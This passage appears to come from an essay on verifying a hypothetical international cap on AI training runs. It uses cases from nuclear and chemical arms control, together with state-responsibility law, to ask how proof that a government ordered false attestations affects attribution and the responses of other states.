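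A gap in the declaration was a poor guide to whether weapons existed. Suppose, again only for illustration, that serious gaps would appear with probability 0.95 if Iraq was hiding weapons and 0.85 if it had destroyed them without keeping records. The ratio is 1.12, which would raise a government's estimate that Iraq had weapons from 50% to about 53%. Governments were more certain than that largely because they already believed in the weapons, and that belief also made the declaration look like a lie. The condition in *Lucas* that independent evidence must prove the lie guards against this kind of circular reasoning.

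Iraq's history gave some reason for suspicion. Iraq had hidden its biological weapons programme for years and admitted the full extent only after Hussein Kamel fled to Jordan in August 1995. Amir al-Saadi, Saddam's science adviser, cited an old Arabic proverb, "You overlook many truths from a liar."

### What Iraq was hiding instead

In 2002 and 2003 Iraqi officials were still concealing things from inspectors, much of it deliberately and directed by senior leaders. The Iraq Survey Group found that the concealment often had a purpose other than protecting banned weapons.

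- The minister of military industrialisation, Abd al-Tawab Huwaysh, told his managers to hide papers that would have revealed illegal purchases of conventional arms from Russia, Belarus and the former Yugoslavia.
- Security officers hid records of prisoners and human rights violations, as well as anything about Saddam's family.
- Saddam avoided the inspectors because he thought they could pinpoint his location for American bombers.
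- From 1998 Iraq withheld an air force document on its use of chemical weapons against Iran in the 1980s, partly because it feared that Iran would claim compensation.

The army also kept moving air defence equipment to protect it from cruise missiles, and the leadership did not consider that this might look suspicious.

Testimony from insiders might not have corrected the mistake. Saddam had let his generals think he had something in reserve, and when he told them in December 2002 that Iraq had no such weapons, many were surprised and morale fell. If a general had defected that autumn, he could honestly have told American officials that Iraq was probably hiding chemical weapons. Even Huwaysh, who ran the military industries, began to wonder whether Saddam had hidden something from him, because he could not understand why President Bush was so sure.

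### Signed statements under threat of death

Iraq made its staff sign statements about banned material several times over a decade. The Survey Group's report is based mostly on interviews with former officials, some of them in detention, so the details are less certain than they would be with signed copies of the statements.

| Date | Who signed | What they stated or promised |
|---|---|---|
| 1993, and again in 1994–95 | An employee of the military industries | That he was under orders to comply with UN restrictions, on pain of death |
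| After August 1995 | About 500 nuclear scientists and officials | That they would hide neither equipment nor documents |
| 1996 | Weapons scientists | That they would hand over any weapons documents in their homes, or risk execution |
| 1997 | Huwaysh's employees | That they had no weapons-related documents or equipment, on pain of death |
| 1999 | Employees of the military industries | That they would not import restricted materials or withhold documents |
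| January 2003 | Republican Guard commanders | That there were no banned weapons in their units |

In the last case, the head of the office that dealt with the inspectors met the commanders on 25 January 2003 and told them to sign. The government would hold them responsible if inspectors found any such weapons in their units or areas. The commanders then set up committees to make sure no evidence of old weapons remained.

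These statements resemble compelled attestations in almost every way. The state dictated what its people had to sign and, in several cases, threatened to kill those who did not comply. But the Survey Group's findings suggest that what the commanders had to sign in 2003 was largely true. The Group thought the forms were useful to the regime as documents to show the UN, and perhaps also as a way to stop scientists from doing unauthorised research. After the 1997 order, scientists gave up rooms full of documents. Huwaysh passed these to the same office that handled the inspectors, and was not sure what became of them.

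It can be hard to tell from an intercepted message whether officers were ordered to lie or only to sign an attestation. On 5 February 2003, Powell played the Security Council a recording, dated 30 January, in which an officer at Republican Guard headquarters discussed inspectors looking for "forbidden ammo". Powell presented it, together with an instruction to clear out scrap areas and abandoned areas, as evidence that Iraq was hiding weapons. Even if the recording was genuine, the officers may only have been checking for leftovers that could get them punished, given what the commanders had heard five days earlier.

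The likelihood ratio of 100 applies to an order that shows the person giving it knew the statement was false, for example because it supplies a false number to replace a true one. A message such as "every officer must sign by Friday or face dismissal" should have a ratio close to 1, because an honest government worried about missing the AI treaty's deadline could also send it.

### Inspecting instead of inferring

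A suspected lie is a good reason to inspect. Between 27 November 2002 and 18 March 2003, UN inspectors carried out 731 inspections at 411 Iraqi sites, 88 of which they had never visited before. They found the illegal missiles, which Iraq started to destroy on 1 March, but no stocks of chemical or biological weapons. Each empty site should have lowered the odds that such stocks existed, and by a lot if intelligence agencies had pointed to that specific site.

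The White House document said that Iraq moved its weapons "constantly", which would explain any empty sites. This is possible, but if weapons are so easy to move that inspectors would rarely find them, a failed inspection proves little. A government that would treat a discovery as proof of guilt cannot also treat an empty building as proof of concealment, so the case for war has to rest on other evidence.

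If an attestation leaves out a building that satellites show drawing 200 megawatts, a verifier of AI limits can record the omission and demand access. Once the verifier has shown that the building is a data centre covered by the treaty, it can charge the state with filing an incomplete declaration. It needs evidence of what the chips were doing before it says that the state trained a forbidden model there.

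## When a company's violation becomes the state's deliberate act

A verifier who knows what the chips were doing may still know only that a company broke the rules. A company's acts do not automatically count as its government's; they must be legally attributed to the state. When the state orders an officer to sign a false attestation, that order makes the attestation attributable to the state. It is much weaker grounds for attributing the training run that the attestation hides.

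### The rules on attribution

The standard rules come from the International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, which adopted 59 articles on state responsibility in 2001. The articles are not a treaty, and the General Assembly only took note of them, but courts use them often. The United Nations' *Materials on the Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2012) reports that international courts, tribunals and other bodies had referred to them 154 times by January 2010. The United Nations' *Responsibility of States for internationally wrongful acts* (2019) adds 86 cases from the three years to January 2019.

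Under Article 2 of the International Law Commission's *Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001), a state commits a wrongful act when conduct is attributable to it and breaches one of its international obligations. Private conduct is not in itself attributable to the state. Four of the articles matter for an officer's attestation.

Article 4 covers state organs, such as ministries, courts and police forces. Rank makes no difference, so a provincial official's conduct counts as much as a minister's. Under Article 7, the state is also responsible for officials who exceed their authority or disobey instructions, provided they act in an official capacity. A government can therefore deny responsibility for a company's conduct much more easily than for a deputy minister's.

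Article 5 covers bodies that are not state organs but hold some public power by law, such as a private security firm that guards prisoners. Their conduct is an act of the state only when they are using that power. The commission's commentary gives the example of a railway company with police powers, which acts for the state when it polices but not when it sells tickets.

Article 8 covers private people who act on a state's instructions or under its direction or control. Any one of the three is enough, but it must relate to the particular conduct that broke the law. In *Nicaragua v. United States*, the International Court of Justice held the United States responsible for its own support of the contras, rebels it had financed, trained and equipped. The court did not hold it responsible for the contras' abuses of civilians, because nobody had shown that the United States had effective control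 of the operations in which those abuses took place. The war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia later preferred a looser test of "overall control". In the Bosnian genocide case, the International Court of Justice rejected that test for state responsibility because it stretched the necessary connection "almost to breaking point".

Article 11 covers conduct that a state acknowledges and adopts as its own afterward. When militants seized the American embassy in Tehran in 1979, Iran was at first responsible only for failing to protect it. Then Ayatollah Khomeini approved the occupation and the authorities decided to continue it, and the court treated the occupation itself as Iran's act. According to the commentary, praise or approval is normally not enough, and the adoption must be clear and unequivocal.

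In the invented case, the articles apply differently to the false attestation and to the training run.

| Article | The false attestation | The training run |
|---|---|---|
| 4: state organs | The official's order is the state's act, though the officer's signature is not | Attributable only if a ministry or state laboratory did the training |
| 5: public authority | Attributable if the law gives the firm a public certifying role | Not attributable if the run was commercial work |
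| 8: instructions, direction or control | Attributable once someone proves the order | Attributable only if the state ordered or controlled this run |
| 11: adoption | Attributable if the government presents the statement as its own | Attributable if the government openly takes the run as its own |

### An order to sign does not reach back to the run

Suppose the verifier obtains a single document, a draft attestation in which a ministry lawyer has replaced the true figure of 3 × 10²⁴ with 8 × 10²³. The lawyer's edit is an act of the state under Article 4. The officers signed on the ministry's instructions, so under Article 8 their false statements are acts of the state too. But the edit did not instruct anyone to train a model, and the ministry may have learned of the training run only afterwards.

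A state is responsible only for conduct that breaches its own obligations, and a treaty might place the duty to attest truthfully on the officers alone. The government could then admit giving the order but argue that it had breached no obligation of its own. A provision forbidding each party to order or induce a false attestation would rule out that argument.

Hiding a company's run probably does not make it the state's own under Article 11, which requires the state to acknowledge and adopt the conduct. Concealment is almost the opposite of acknowledgement, and a state can benefit from a wrong without adopting it. In the *Nikolić* case of 2002, unknown men had seized a suspect in the Federal Republic of Yugoslavia and taken him across the border into Bosnia, where he ended up with the NATO-led force. The Yugoslav tribunal found that the force and the prosecutors were each a "mere beneficiary"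 of the kidnapping and had not adopted it. A ministry that privately welcomes a firm's illegal model may be in the same position. But if the ministry copies the model onto its own servers and uses it, that is a new act by a state organ, which a treaty could prohibit separately.

To attribute the run to the state, the verifier needs evidence about the run itself. Any of the following would help:

- an instruction to train the model, dated before training began;
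- a contract in which the ministry specified how much computation to use;
- minutes showing that directors appointed by the state voted for this run;
- messages in which officials started, paused or redirected it.

State ownership of a firm is not enough to attribute the firm's conduct to the state. The commentary in the United Nations collection cites a case in which a tribunal did not attribute a state-owned oil company's seizure of property to the state, because there was no proof that the state had used its ownership to direct the seizure. Tribunals did attribute companies' conduct to the state in other cases, where the evidence showed that the government had used its control of the company to get a particular result. Subsidies, cheap electricity and security clearances resemble the help that the United States gave the contras. They may show that the government knew about the run, but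 not that it directed it.

Vague instructions also protect a government. According to the commentary, a state that gives lawful instructions to private people does not generally take on the risk that those people will act unlawfully in carrying them out. A minister who tells a firm to build the world's best model by June, and avoids mentioning the cap, may have arranged a violation that Article 8 does not attribute to the state.

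*Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (2026) similarly distinguishes which state's AI system carried out a cyber operation, who deployed it, and who commanded the deployment. A finding on one does not settle the others. For a training run, a verifier could separately record whose chips were used, which firm ran them, and who decided to carry it out.

### A state can be responsible without meaning to be

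A lawyer might object that this effort is unnecessary. International law has no general requirement of fault. According to the commentary on Article 2, only the state's act matters, not its intent, unless the obligation itself includes a mental element. In that case, the verifier could establish a breach without finding the minister's order.

A treaty can also make the state responsible for what its companies do. Under the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, governments bear international responsibility for their countries' activities in space, including those of private companies. An AI treaty could apply the same rule to large training runs, making the state responsible whether or not it had instructed the company. The commission's articles allow states to agree on special rules that replace the general ones.

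If the government itself files a declaration that omits the run, the false declaration is an act of a state organ and a breach in its own right. Under a reporting duty, the government's silence would also be a breach. Baker and colleagues list the attribution of corporate violations among the unsolved problems of AI verification, and suggest reporting requirements as a possible answer. A cloud provider or host government should usually notice a violation on its computers or territory before an international verifier does, so either would need to explain a failure to report.

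The objection is right about responsibility under a strict treaty, but it is weaker if the treaty requires only due diligence, meaning reasonable efforts to prevent violations. Governments with large private AI industries may well insist on due diligence, because they will not want to guarantee every firm's conduct. A government that licensed and inspected its data centres but was still deceived would then have a defence. Proof that the same government told the officers what to write would defeat that defence, at least from the date of the order. If the run was still under way then, the government also knew of a violation it could have stopped.

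The Bosnian case shows that a state can be responsible for failing to prevent an act even when the act itself is not attributed to it. The court did not attribute the Srebrenica massacre to Serbia, because it found neither instructions nor effective control, but it still held that Serbia had broken its duty to prevent genocide. A government might be glad to accept the equivalent outcome under an AI treaty, admitting to poor supervision to escape the charge of having ordered the run.

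### What deliberateness can still change

Article 26 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties obliges parties to perform their treaties in good faith, and a ministry that scripts lies for its officers to tell the verifier is plainly not doing so. But this duty may add little, because the International Court of Justice said in a 1988 case between Nicaragua and Honduras that good faith does not create an obligation where none would otherwise exist. Unless the treaty explicitly bans ordering a false attestation, a court would probably treat the ordered lie as a bad way of breaking the duty to declare, with no separate consequences.

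Article 40 of the commission's articles covers especially serious breaches, those involving "gross or systematic" failures. The commentary defines a systematic violation as one carried out in an organised and deliberate way, and drafting a false figure for five officers to sign fits that description well. But the verifier can't rely on Article 40, because it applies only to peremptory norms, the few rules that states cannot set aside even by treaty, such as the prohibitions on aggression, genocide, slavery and torture. Other rules can gain that status, but no limit on AI training is close to doing so.

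When a state seriously breaches such a norm, Article 41 requires other states to cooperate to end the breach and forbids them to recognise the resulting situation as lawful or help maintain it. An AI treaty could apply these duties to deliberate violations, but it would have to do so expressly. For example, it could forbid every party to buy access to a model that another party had trained in secret.

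Deliberateness does not increase the damages a state owes either. Damages between states are meant to compensate, and according to the commentary, international law does not recognise punitive damages even for serious breaches of peremptory norms.

The right to end or suspend the treaty is more promising. It comes from Article 60 of the Vienna Convention, not the commission's articles, and allows other parties to respond to a "material breach", meaning a repudiation of the treaty or the violation of a provision essential to its object or purpose. Intent is not part of this definition, so an accidental run of 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP could qualify, while a deliberate lie about a minor address might not.

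Proof of an ordered lie would still strengthen the case. Honest reporting is arguably essential to any treaty that depends on verification, and a government that organises false reports has behaved as if the treaty did not bind it. There is some precedent for giving weight to such conduct. In 1971 the International Court of Justice advised that the United Nations had validly ended South Africa's mandate over Namibia because of what the Court described as a deliberate and persistent violation. In a treaty with many members, the others can respond by unanimous agreement. One member can also suspend its own obligations if the breach radically changes everyone's position, as a secret lead in AI plausibly would.

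Evidence that the state acted deliberately perhaps matters most when deciding whether to help the state or punish it, a choice that no treaty article settles. A regulator that overlooked a data centre may need better meters and more inspectors, but sending meters to a ministry that hid the data centre would accomplish nothing. Findlay (2016), in *IAEA Noncompliance Reporting and the Iran Case*, argues that the IAEA's leaders need discretion to distinguish inadvertent, technical violations from systematic and wilful ones.

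### South Korea in 2004

The IAEA's record is the best available test of whether the distinction matters. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) assessed 24 of the agency's verification tools for possible use on AI. The record of the agency's board, made up of 35 member states, also shows what happens after the tools find something.

Under the IAEA's prescribed process, inspectors report non-compliance to the director general, who passes the report to the board, which must report any non-compliance it finds to the UN Security Council. But the members have never agreed on a definition of non-compliance. None of the cases Findlay examined in *Proliferation Alert! The IAEA and Non-Compliance Reporting* had followed the prescribed process.

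On 23 August 2004, South Korea told the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) about secret uranium enrichment experiments. The IAEA (2004) announced that it had sent inspectors and relayed Seoul's statement that the work had taken place without the government's knowledge. *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Republic of Korea* (IAEA, 2004) reports that scientists at the Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute used lasers in 2000 to produce about 0.2 grams of enriched uranium, with an average enrichment of about 10% and a peak of 77%. South Korea stated that some 14 scientists took part and that only the institute's president had authorised the experiments.

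Earlier, in 1982, scientists had dissolved irradiated uranium in Seoul to study how to separate plutonium from it. During the 1980s South Korea had also made about 154 kg of uranium metal without reporting it. The authorities said the government had neither known of nor authorised any of these experiments.

South Korea had also given inspectors false information. The agency asked to visit the laser centre in December 2002 and again in April 2003, but South Korea refused both times. In March 2004 it let inspectors in but did not allow them to take samples, and it still said the laser programme used no nuclear material. The agency had detected traces of plutonium in 1997 and raised the matter in 1999, but South Korea did not admit to the plutonium experiment until March 2004.

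The officials who gave the assurances about the laser programme may have believed them. According to the Nautilus Institute's *South Korea's Nuclear Mis-Adventures*, the research institute did not tell the science ministry about the enrichment until late June 2004, so the ministry broke its reporting duty unknowingly. This resembles the case of a signer from whom others withhold the facts. The agency still attributed the work to the state. Its findings list the experiments as ones that South Korea had conducted and failed to report, with no exception for scientists acting on their own.

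The board discussed the report that November. In the chair's published conclusion (IAEA, 2004), the board called the failure to report a matter of serious concern. It also noted that the quantities were small, the experiments did not seem to have continued, and South Korea had taken corrective action and was cooperating. The board adopted no resolution, made no finding of non-compliance and did not report the matter to the Security Council. The chair did not give the government's claimed ignorance as a reason, though it may have made leniency easier to defend.

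### Iran from 2003 to 2006

Iran's hidden nuclear programme belonged to the state, and outside allegations exposed part of it in 2002. Iranian officials had given inspectors false explanations. According to a Hudson Institute paper, they blamed missing uranium on evaporation from leaky valves to conceal tests at a site called Kalaye. In November 2003 the director general reported that Iran had concealed many nuclear activities and breached its obligations.

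The board still did not send the case to the Security Council. Findlay describes how the United States pressed for the term "non-compliance", expecting it to trigger a referral, while Britain, France and Germany were negotiating with Iran and wanted to avoid one. The agency's lawyers advised that "breach" and "non-compliance" meant the same thing, and the director general wrote "breaches". Meanwhile, Iran agreed to suspend enrichment and to sign a stricter inspection agreement.

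The board found Iran in non-compliance in September 2005 and decided in February 2006 to report it. The Carnegie Endowment (2012) notes that a formal finding took more than two years, although the agency had routinely reported earlier violations by Iraq, Romania and North Korea.

The board did not yet have the archive papers that showed Iranian officials planning their deception. The most visible change between 2003 and 2006 was that Iran restarted uranium conversion in August 2005 and enrichment work the following January. The referral seems to have depended more on this renewed activity and the failure of the negotiations than on any new proof of what Iran's leaders had intended.

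### Comparing the two cases

The South Korean and Iranian cases differ in too many other ways for a comparison to isolate the effect of intent. Adding Libya, which admitted to a secret weapons programme in December 2003, makes the pattern a little clearer.

| | South Korea | Iran | Libya |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account of who was responsible | Scientists, without the government's knowledge | The state, which said its aims were peaceful | The state, which admitted seeking weapons |
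| How the work came out | South Korea's own declaration, after years of questions | Outside allegations | Libya's own disclosure, after secret talks with Britain and the United States |
| Scale | Laboratory experiments | Large enrichment plant under construction | Weapons programme, still incomplete |
| Cooperation | Active from August 2004 | Intermittent | Extensive |
| Relations with the United States | Military ally | Hostile | Hostile but improving |
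| Board's response | Chair's conclusion, no finding | Finding in 2005, referral in 2006 | Finding and report in March 2004, "for information purposes only" |

Alliances probably influenced the agency's decisions in these cases. Goldschmidt (2009), who ran its safeguards department at the time, judges in *Exposing Nuclear Non-compliance* that the failure to report South Korea was at least partly political and set an unfortunate precedent. Global Issues' *The Week the IAEA Applied a Nuclear Double Standard* (2009) goes further, arguing that South Korea had admitted to everything Iran had done up to 2003 and had also enriched uranium to a level that made sense only for weapons.

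The small amounts support the board, although the 77% figure is awkward for Seoul. A 0.2-gram sample of uranium enriched to an average of 10% contains only about 0.02 grams of the isotope needed for a bomb. The agency's benchmark for a first bomb is 25 kg of that isotope in highly enriched uranium, more than a million times as much.

Libya's violation was the most clearly deliberate of the three, yet Libya fared best afterward. Goldschmidt notes that the United States lifted sanctions in 2004 and took Libya off its list of state sponsors of terrorism in 2006, and that Libya took a seat on the Security Council in January 2008. Deliberateness may have influenced whether the board made a finding, since Libya received one and South Korea did not. Cooperation seems to have had more influence on whether punishment followed. Three cases are too few to prove either point, but they count against the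 idea that an authenticated order to lie would automatically lead to a harsh response.

They also raise the question of whether a verifier should consider intent at all. In *The Problem with Nuclear Mind Reading* (2009), Acton argues that it should not, because the agency's inspectors do not and cannot assess a state's intentions, and emphasizing intent turns enforcement debates into endless arguments about ambiguous activities. In his Arms Control Wonk post *Acheson-Lilienthal Already Said It* (2009), he says the focus should be on actions.

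Acton's warning is persuasive when the question is whether a breach has occurred. If an AI treaty required proof of intent to find a breach, every violator would have a reason to argue about motives while the model kept running. His argument is weaker against using an authenticated order after the breach has been established. A ministry's instruction to replace one number with another is itself an action, and it is far less ambiguous than a laboratory with both civilian and military uses. A treaty could therefore have the verifier establish the breach from chips, logs and declarations, and leave the question of who ordered it until the parties choose a response.

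### One man takes the blame

A government that has ordered a violation can also have an individual falsely claim that he acted alone. The best-known example is that of Abdul Qadeer Khan, a metallurgist who had run Pakistan's main uranium enrichment laboratory and supplied nuclear technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. On 4 February 2004 he took full responsibility on state television, saying in English that no government official had authorised him. President Pervez Musharraf pardoned him the next day.

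Khan then spent five years under house arrest, and Pakistan did not let foreign investigators question him in person. In 2008 he withdrew the confession, telling journalists that he had not made it of his own free will. He later said that the army had supervised a shipment of centrifuges to North Korea with Musharraf's knowledge. Pakistan denied this. Khan had an obvious interest in sharing the blame, so his retraction is no more conclusive than his confession. His account may well be true for North Korea and false for Libya.

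To protect himself, Khan wrote his wife a letter in December 2003 that described the nuclear dealings and warned that the authorities might try to get rid of him to cover up what they had asked him to do. The journalist Simon Henderson published extracts in 2009. By then the United States, which wanted Pakistan's help against al-Qaeda, had publicly accepted the official story in his confession and moved on.

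Iraq gave a similar account in August 1995, after Hussein Kamel, Saddam's son-in-law and the former head of the country's weapons industries, fled to Jordan. Iraqi officials took UN inspectors to a chicken farm Kamel had owned, where the inspectors found crates holding more than half a million pages about banned weapons. Iraq claimed that Kamel had hidden the files and misled the inspectors without the leadership's knowledge. But Saddam had himself ordered the secret destruction of weapons in 1991, so he was involved in the concealment.

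Neither story would be much of a legal defence under an AI treaty. Kamel was a minister, and Khan ran a state laboratory. Articles 4 and 7 attribute an official's conduct to the state even when he disobeys, unless he was acting in a purely private capacity. Blaming a rogue company executive would give a government a stronger defence, because his conduct is not attributed to the state by default.

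Iraq's cover story did help the inspectors in one way, because it let Saddam hand over a huge collection of documents without admitting that he had lied. A verifier offered files on a forbidden model may sensibly take them and argue about the cover story later.

### Do attestations make scapegoats easier to find?

Attestations could make it easier for a state to blame an individual for its own violation. Pakistan had to persuade Khan, a national hero, to confess on television. Under an attestation rule, the government would already have a false statement signed by an officer, and could say that the officer had deceived both the ministry and the verifier. It could choose expendable people for the posts that sign. Its own law against false attestations, which the treaty probably requires, would also give it a respectable reason to arrest them. An imprisoned officer would be officially guilty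 and unavailable to the verifier, much as Khan was under house arrest.

But a signature requirement complicates the scapegoat's story. No one else had signed for the exports, so Khan could claim that he had acted alone. If five officers sign, the government has to explain why all five lied without any official noticing. If it blames only one, the other four have to claim that he fooled them, and the verifier can question each of them about a run that used three times the permitted computation. The government also has to explain its own licences and power allocations. As Rodchenkov's case showed, a person who expected protection may talk once the state turns on him.

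Which effect is stronger probably depends on whether the officers can talk freely. South Korea let the agency interview some of the scientists involved, examine records and seal dismantled equipment. Pakistan kept Khan away from foreign investigators. These responses are informative because an innocent government has less to lose than a guilty one from giving investigators access. It may still have reasons to refuse, and Pakistan could fairly say that Khan knew its nuclear secrets.

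A rough calculation shows how strong the evidence from a refusal might be. It keeps the earlier assumption that governments direct one in five violations, and assumes that an innocent government would give the verifier private access to the accused officer 70% of the time and a guilty one 10% of the time. A refusal is then three times as likely from a guilty government (90% against 30%), and raises the chance that the government directed the violation from 20% to 43%. Granting access lowers that chance to about 3%, before the officer has said anything. These percentages are guesses, and even if they are right, a refusal doesn't settle whether the government directed the violation.

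A treaty could include this test. A government that blames the officer who signed a false attestation would have to allow that officer one more interview, in a third country, before any trial begins. It would also have to surrender or destroy the model that the officer had supposedly trained against the government's wishes. The parties could agree in advance that if the government refused, they would treat the officer's conduct as the state's own. The commission's articles leave them free to set special rules like this. A government could still coach an officer or threaten relatives who stayed behind, but a confession and a pardon would no longer be enough to close the case.

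## Whether proof of intent changes what other states do

Keeping a case open is useful only if other governments eventually act on it. Fred Iklé, an American strategist who later headed the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, made this point in "After Detection—What?", a 1961 article in *Foreign Affairs*. Diplomats were arguing about how to detect secret nuclear tests, and Iklé thought they were neglecting what should happen after a test was detected. He had already argued in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (1960) that the risk of detection deters a government only if it fears that the consequences will outweigh its gains.

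*Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"* (Roberts 2001) quotes Iklé's warning that a violator may expect to "discourage, circumvent, or absorb our reaction". Iklé called a response restorative if it only recreates the military situation that would have existed without the treaty. Under an AI treaty, that could mean letting everyone else train models as large as the forbidden one, which would leave the violator with its head start. A government that expects nothing worse has little to lose by cheating, so Iklé thought that deterrence also required punitive measures. He argued that a violation should build support for these measures by dispelling doubts about the violator's intentions. An authenticated order to lie should dispel more of those doubts than the violation alone.

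The evidence also has to persuade people outside the government that collected it. Roberts writes that many American allies lost confidence in US evidence after the Reagan administration failed to build support for its "yellow rain" claims, which accused the Soviet Union and its proxies of using chemical and biological weapons in Afghanistan and Southeast Asia. He adds that some governments must find it more convenient to argue about evidence than to join in punishing a violator. A ministry's written order would leave them less to dispute, but it would not give a distant country a reason to bear the economic cost of sanctions over a violation that hardly threatens it.

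### Help or punishment

Scholars disagree about how much punishment treaties need. In *On Compliance*, Chayes and Chayes (1993) hold that states seldom break treaties deliberately. More often, the text is ambiguous, the state lacks the means to comply, or the changes the treaty demands take time. Four years after governments signed the Montreal Protocol on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, only about half of its members had fully reported their consumption of those chemicals. Most of the others were developing countries that could not report fully without technical help. Sanctions would have achieved little there, and Chayes and Chayes consider sanctions in general costly, hard to organise and of doubtful effect.

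In *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) reply that states comply mostly because they sign treaties that require little of them. They imagine a school board member who counts wrong notes at concerts and finds that orchestras with fewer rehearsals play as accurately as the rest. She concludes that rehearsals are useless, but those orchestras may have switched to easier music.

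Downs and his co-authors call a treaty deep if it makes states depart far from what they would otherwise have done. In their model, two countries start with tariffs of 100% and agree to cut them, and each can retaliate against cheating by raising its own tariffs again. Two periods of retaliation can sustain a cut of 5%. Even permanent retaliation cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37%, because the temptation to cheat grows faster than the treaty's benefits as the cuts deepen. A cap on AI training would be deep for any government that badly wanted a larger model.

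Proof of an ordered lie is useful on both views. The excuses that Chayes and Chayes accept all depend on good faith, and ambiguous wording does not explain why a ministry would change 3 × 10²⁴ to 8 × 10²³. They also expect deliberate breaches to provoke more than a proportionate response. They argue that if the Soviet Union had built a missile defence system with no treaty in force, the United States would have answered with a suitable military or political move, but that building the same system in breach of the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty would have brought hostility "across the board". Antonia Chayes was blunter about arms control in *Security in an Age of Anxiety*, writing that the would-be violator "needs to be deterred".

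Downs and colleagues argue that a punishment must hurt the violator at least as much as the violation helped it, whatever the motive. But a threat can influence a government only if the violation is a choice. Punishing a state for a clerk's arithmetic error burdens the states that impose the punishment and deters nobody, so it helps to know that an official gave an order. Downs and colleagues' own evidence against the benign view of violations relies on deceit of this kind. The Washington naval treaty of the 1920s left terms such as "naval base" undefined, but that ambiguity cannot explain why a Japanese cruiser was 20% larger than Japan had announced.

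How strongly other states respond still does not depend only on whether a breach was deliberate. The ABM Treaty required early-warning radars to stand on the edge of a country's territory and face outwards. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built one near Krasnoyarsk, about 700 km from the nearest border and pointing across Siberia, and said it was for tracking objects in space. Chayes and Chayes report that people widely regarded it as a deliberate and egregious breach. The United States never seriously considered leaving the treaty, because the radar did not threaten the central bargain against missile defences. Instead, the United States pressed the Soviet Union for years, linking the dispute to progress on other agreements, until the Soviet government admitted the breach and agreed to remove the radar.

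### The 9M729 missile

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 km, and the two countries destroyed more than 2,600 of them. In *Director of National Intelligence Daniel Coats on Russia's INF Treaty Violation*, Coats says Russia probably began secret work on a banned cruise missile, the 9M729, by the mid-2000s.

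The Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* cites press reports that American officials noticed suspicious activity as early as 2008. They raised it with Russia in 2013 and accused Russia publicly in July 2014, but did not describe the missile or the evidence. Russia denied the accusation and acknowledged that the missile existed only after the United States published its Russian designation in late 2017. Russia then said it could not reach the prohibited range. In November 2018, a Russian deputy foreign minister said the missile had flown less than 480 km in a test at its maximum range.

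President Trump announced on 20 October 2018 that the United States would leave the treaty. He cited Russia's violation and China, which had never joined and so was free to build such missiles. Coats gave the first detailed public account of the violation about six weeks later. On 4 December NATO's foreign ministers declared that allies had concluded the 9M729 violated the treaty, and the United States gave Russia 60 days to return to compliance.

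Russia offered to show that the missile could not fly that far if the United States would show that its launchers in Romania could not fire banned cruise missiles. American officials replied that Russia had to destroy the missile and its launchers. On 23 January 2019 Russia displayed the missile's canister to foreign military attachés and journalists, and explained that the missile was slightly longer than a permitted model because it had a larger warhead and guidance system. NATO governments sent nobody, and American officials pointed out that nobody could tell how far the missile could fly by looking at a stationary canister. Both countries suspended the treaty on 2 February, and it lapsed on 2 August.

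### What evidence of intent contributed

Coats's public evidence of intent was a pattern in the tests, not a leaked order. The treaty let a country test a missile beyond 500 km from a fixed launcher if it planned to base the missile on ships or aircraft. Russia tested the 9M729 well beyond 500 km from a fixed launcher, then at less than 500 km from a mobile one. Either kind of test could look legal alone, but together they gave Russia a mobile missile with a banned range. Coats said the programme "appeared purposefully designed to disguise" what Russia was testing.

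In this case, the evidence of intent was almost inseparable from the evidence of the violation, because the plan to base the missile on land made the long flights illegal. A large enough run would break an AI cap regardless of what anyone planned, so an order to lie would be a separate piece of evidence.

To find a violation, allies needed evidence of the missile's range and mobility. The Dutch government told parliament that autumn that its own intelligence confirmed the American claim. Russia's shifting denials probably helped persuade allies to hold Moscow responsible for the treaty's collapse, even though Washington was the one leaving. In February 2019, NATO's *Statement on Russia's failure to comply with the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty* (2019) cited almost six years of American and allied efforts to engage Russia.

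None of this made Russia comply. Evidence of deceit also cannot explain the American decision to withdraw, because the detailed public account came afterward, though officials had seen the intelligence for years. NATO's defence ministers said in June 2019 that they did not intend to deploy new land-based nuclear missiles in Europe. The proof of deceit seems to have affected whom governments blamed more than what they did.

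Better evidence about the range appeared later. Reuters' *Russia uses missile in Ukraine that led Trump to quit nuclear treaty* (October 2025) reported Ukrainian statements that Russia had fired the missile at Ukraine 23 times since August. In a further Reuters report, published by The Jerusalem Post in February 2026, experts said images of debris strongly indicated the 9M729. Ukrainian prosecutors said one of the missiles had flown more than 1,200 km. That is hard to reconcile with a maximum of 480 km, though Russia could conceivably have extended the range after the treaty ended.

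### How long exposure takes

The table gives approximate delays between a false statement and strong public evidence that the state was behind it. Choosing the dates requires some judgement. For Iran, the second date is when researchers published the altered company record, not when Israel seized the archive.

| Case | False statement | Evidence public | Delay | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
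| Krasnoyarsk radar | 1983 | 1989 | 6 years | Soviet admission, radar removed |
| Soviet talking points on biological weapons | 1990 | 2009 | 19 years | No penalty; the Soviet Union no longer existed |
| Iraq's denial of biological weapons | 1991 | 1995 | 4 years | Inspections and sanctions continued |
| Khan's confession | 2004 | 2009, still disputed | 5 years | No penalty for Pakistan |
| Iran's uranium mine | 2004 | 2020 | 16 years | Finding of breach in 2025, on other grounds |
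| Syrian death certificates | 2011 | 2014 | 3 years | US sanctions law in 2019, trials in Germany from 2020 |
| Moscow doping laboratory | 2012 | 2016 | 4 years | Sanctions, later halved |
| 9M729 missile | 2013 | 2018 | 5 years | Treaty ended in 2019 |
| Flight MH17 | 2014 | 2018 | 4 years | Dutch convictions in 2022, European court ruling in 2025 |

The median delay is five years, and the true figure is probably longer because the table omits lies that nobody has exposed yet. Intelligence agencies often know sooner, but a government can hardly use evidence it keeps secret to build a coalition.

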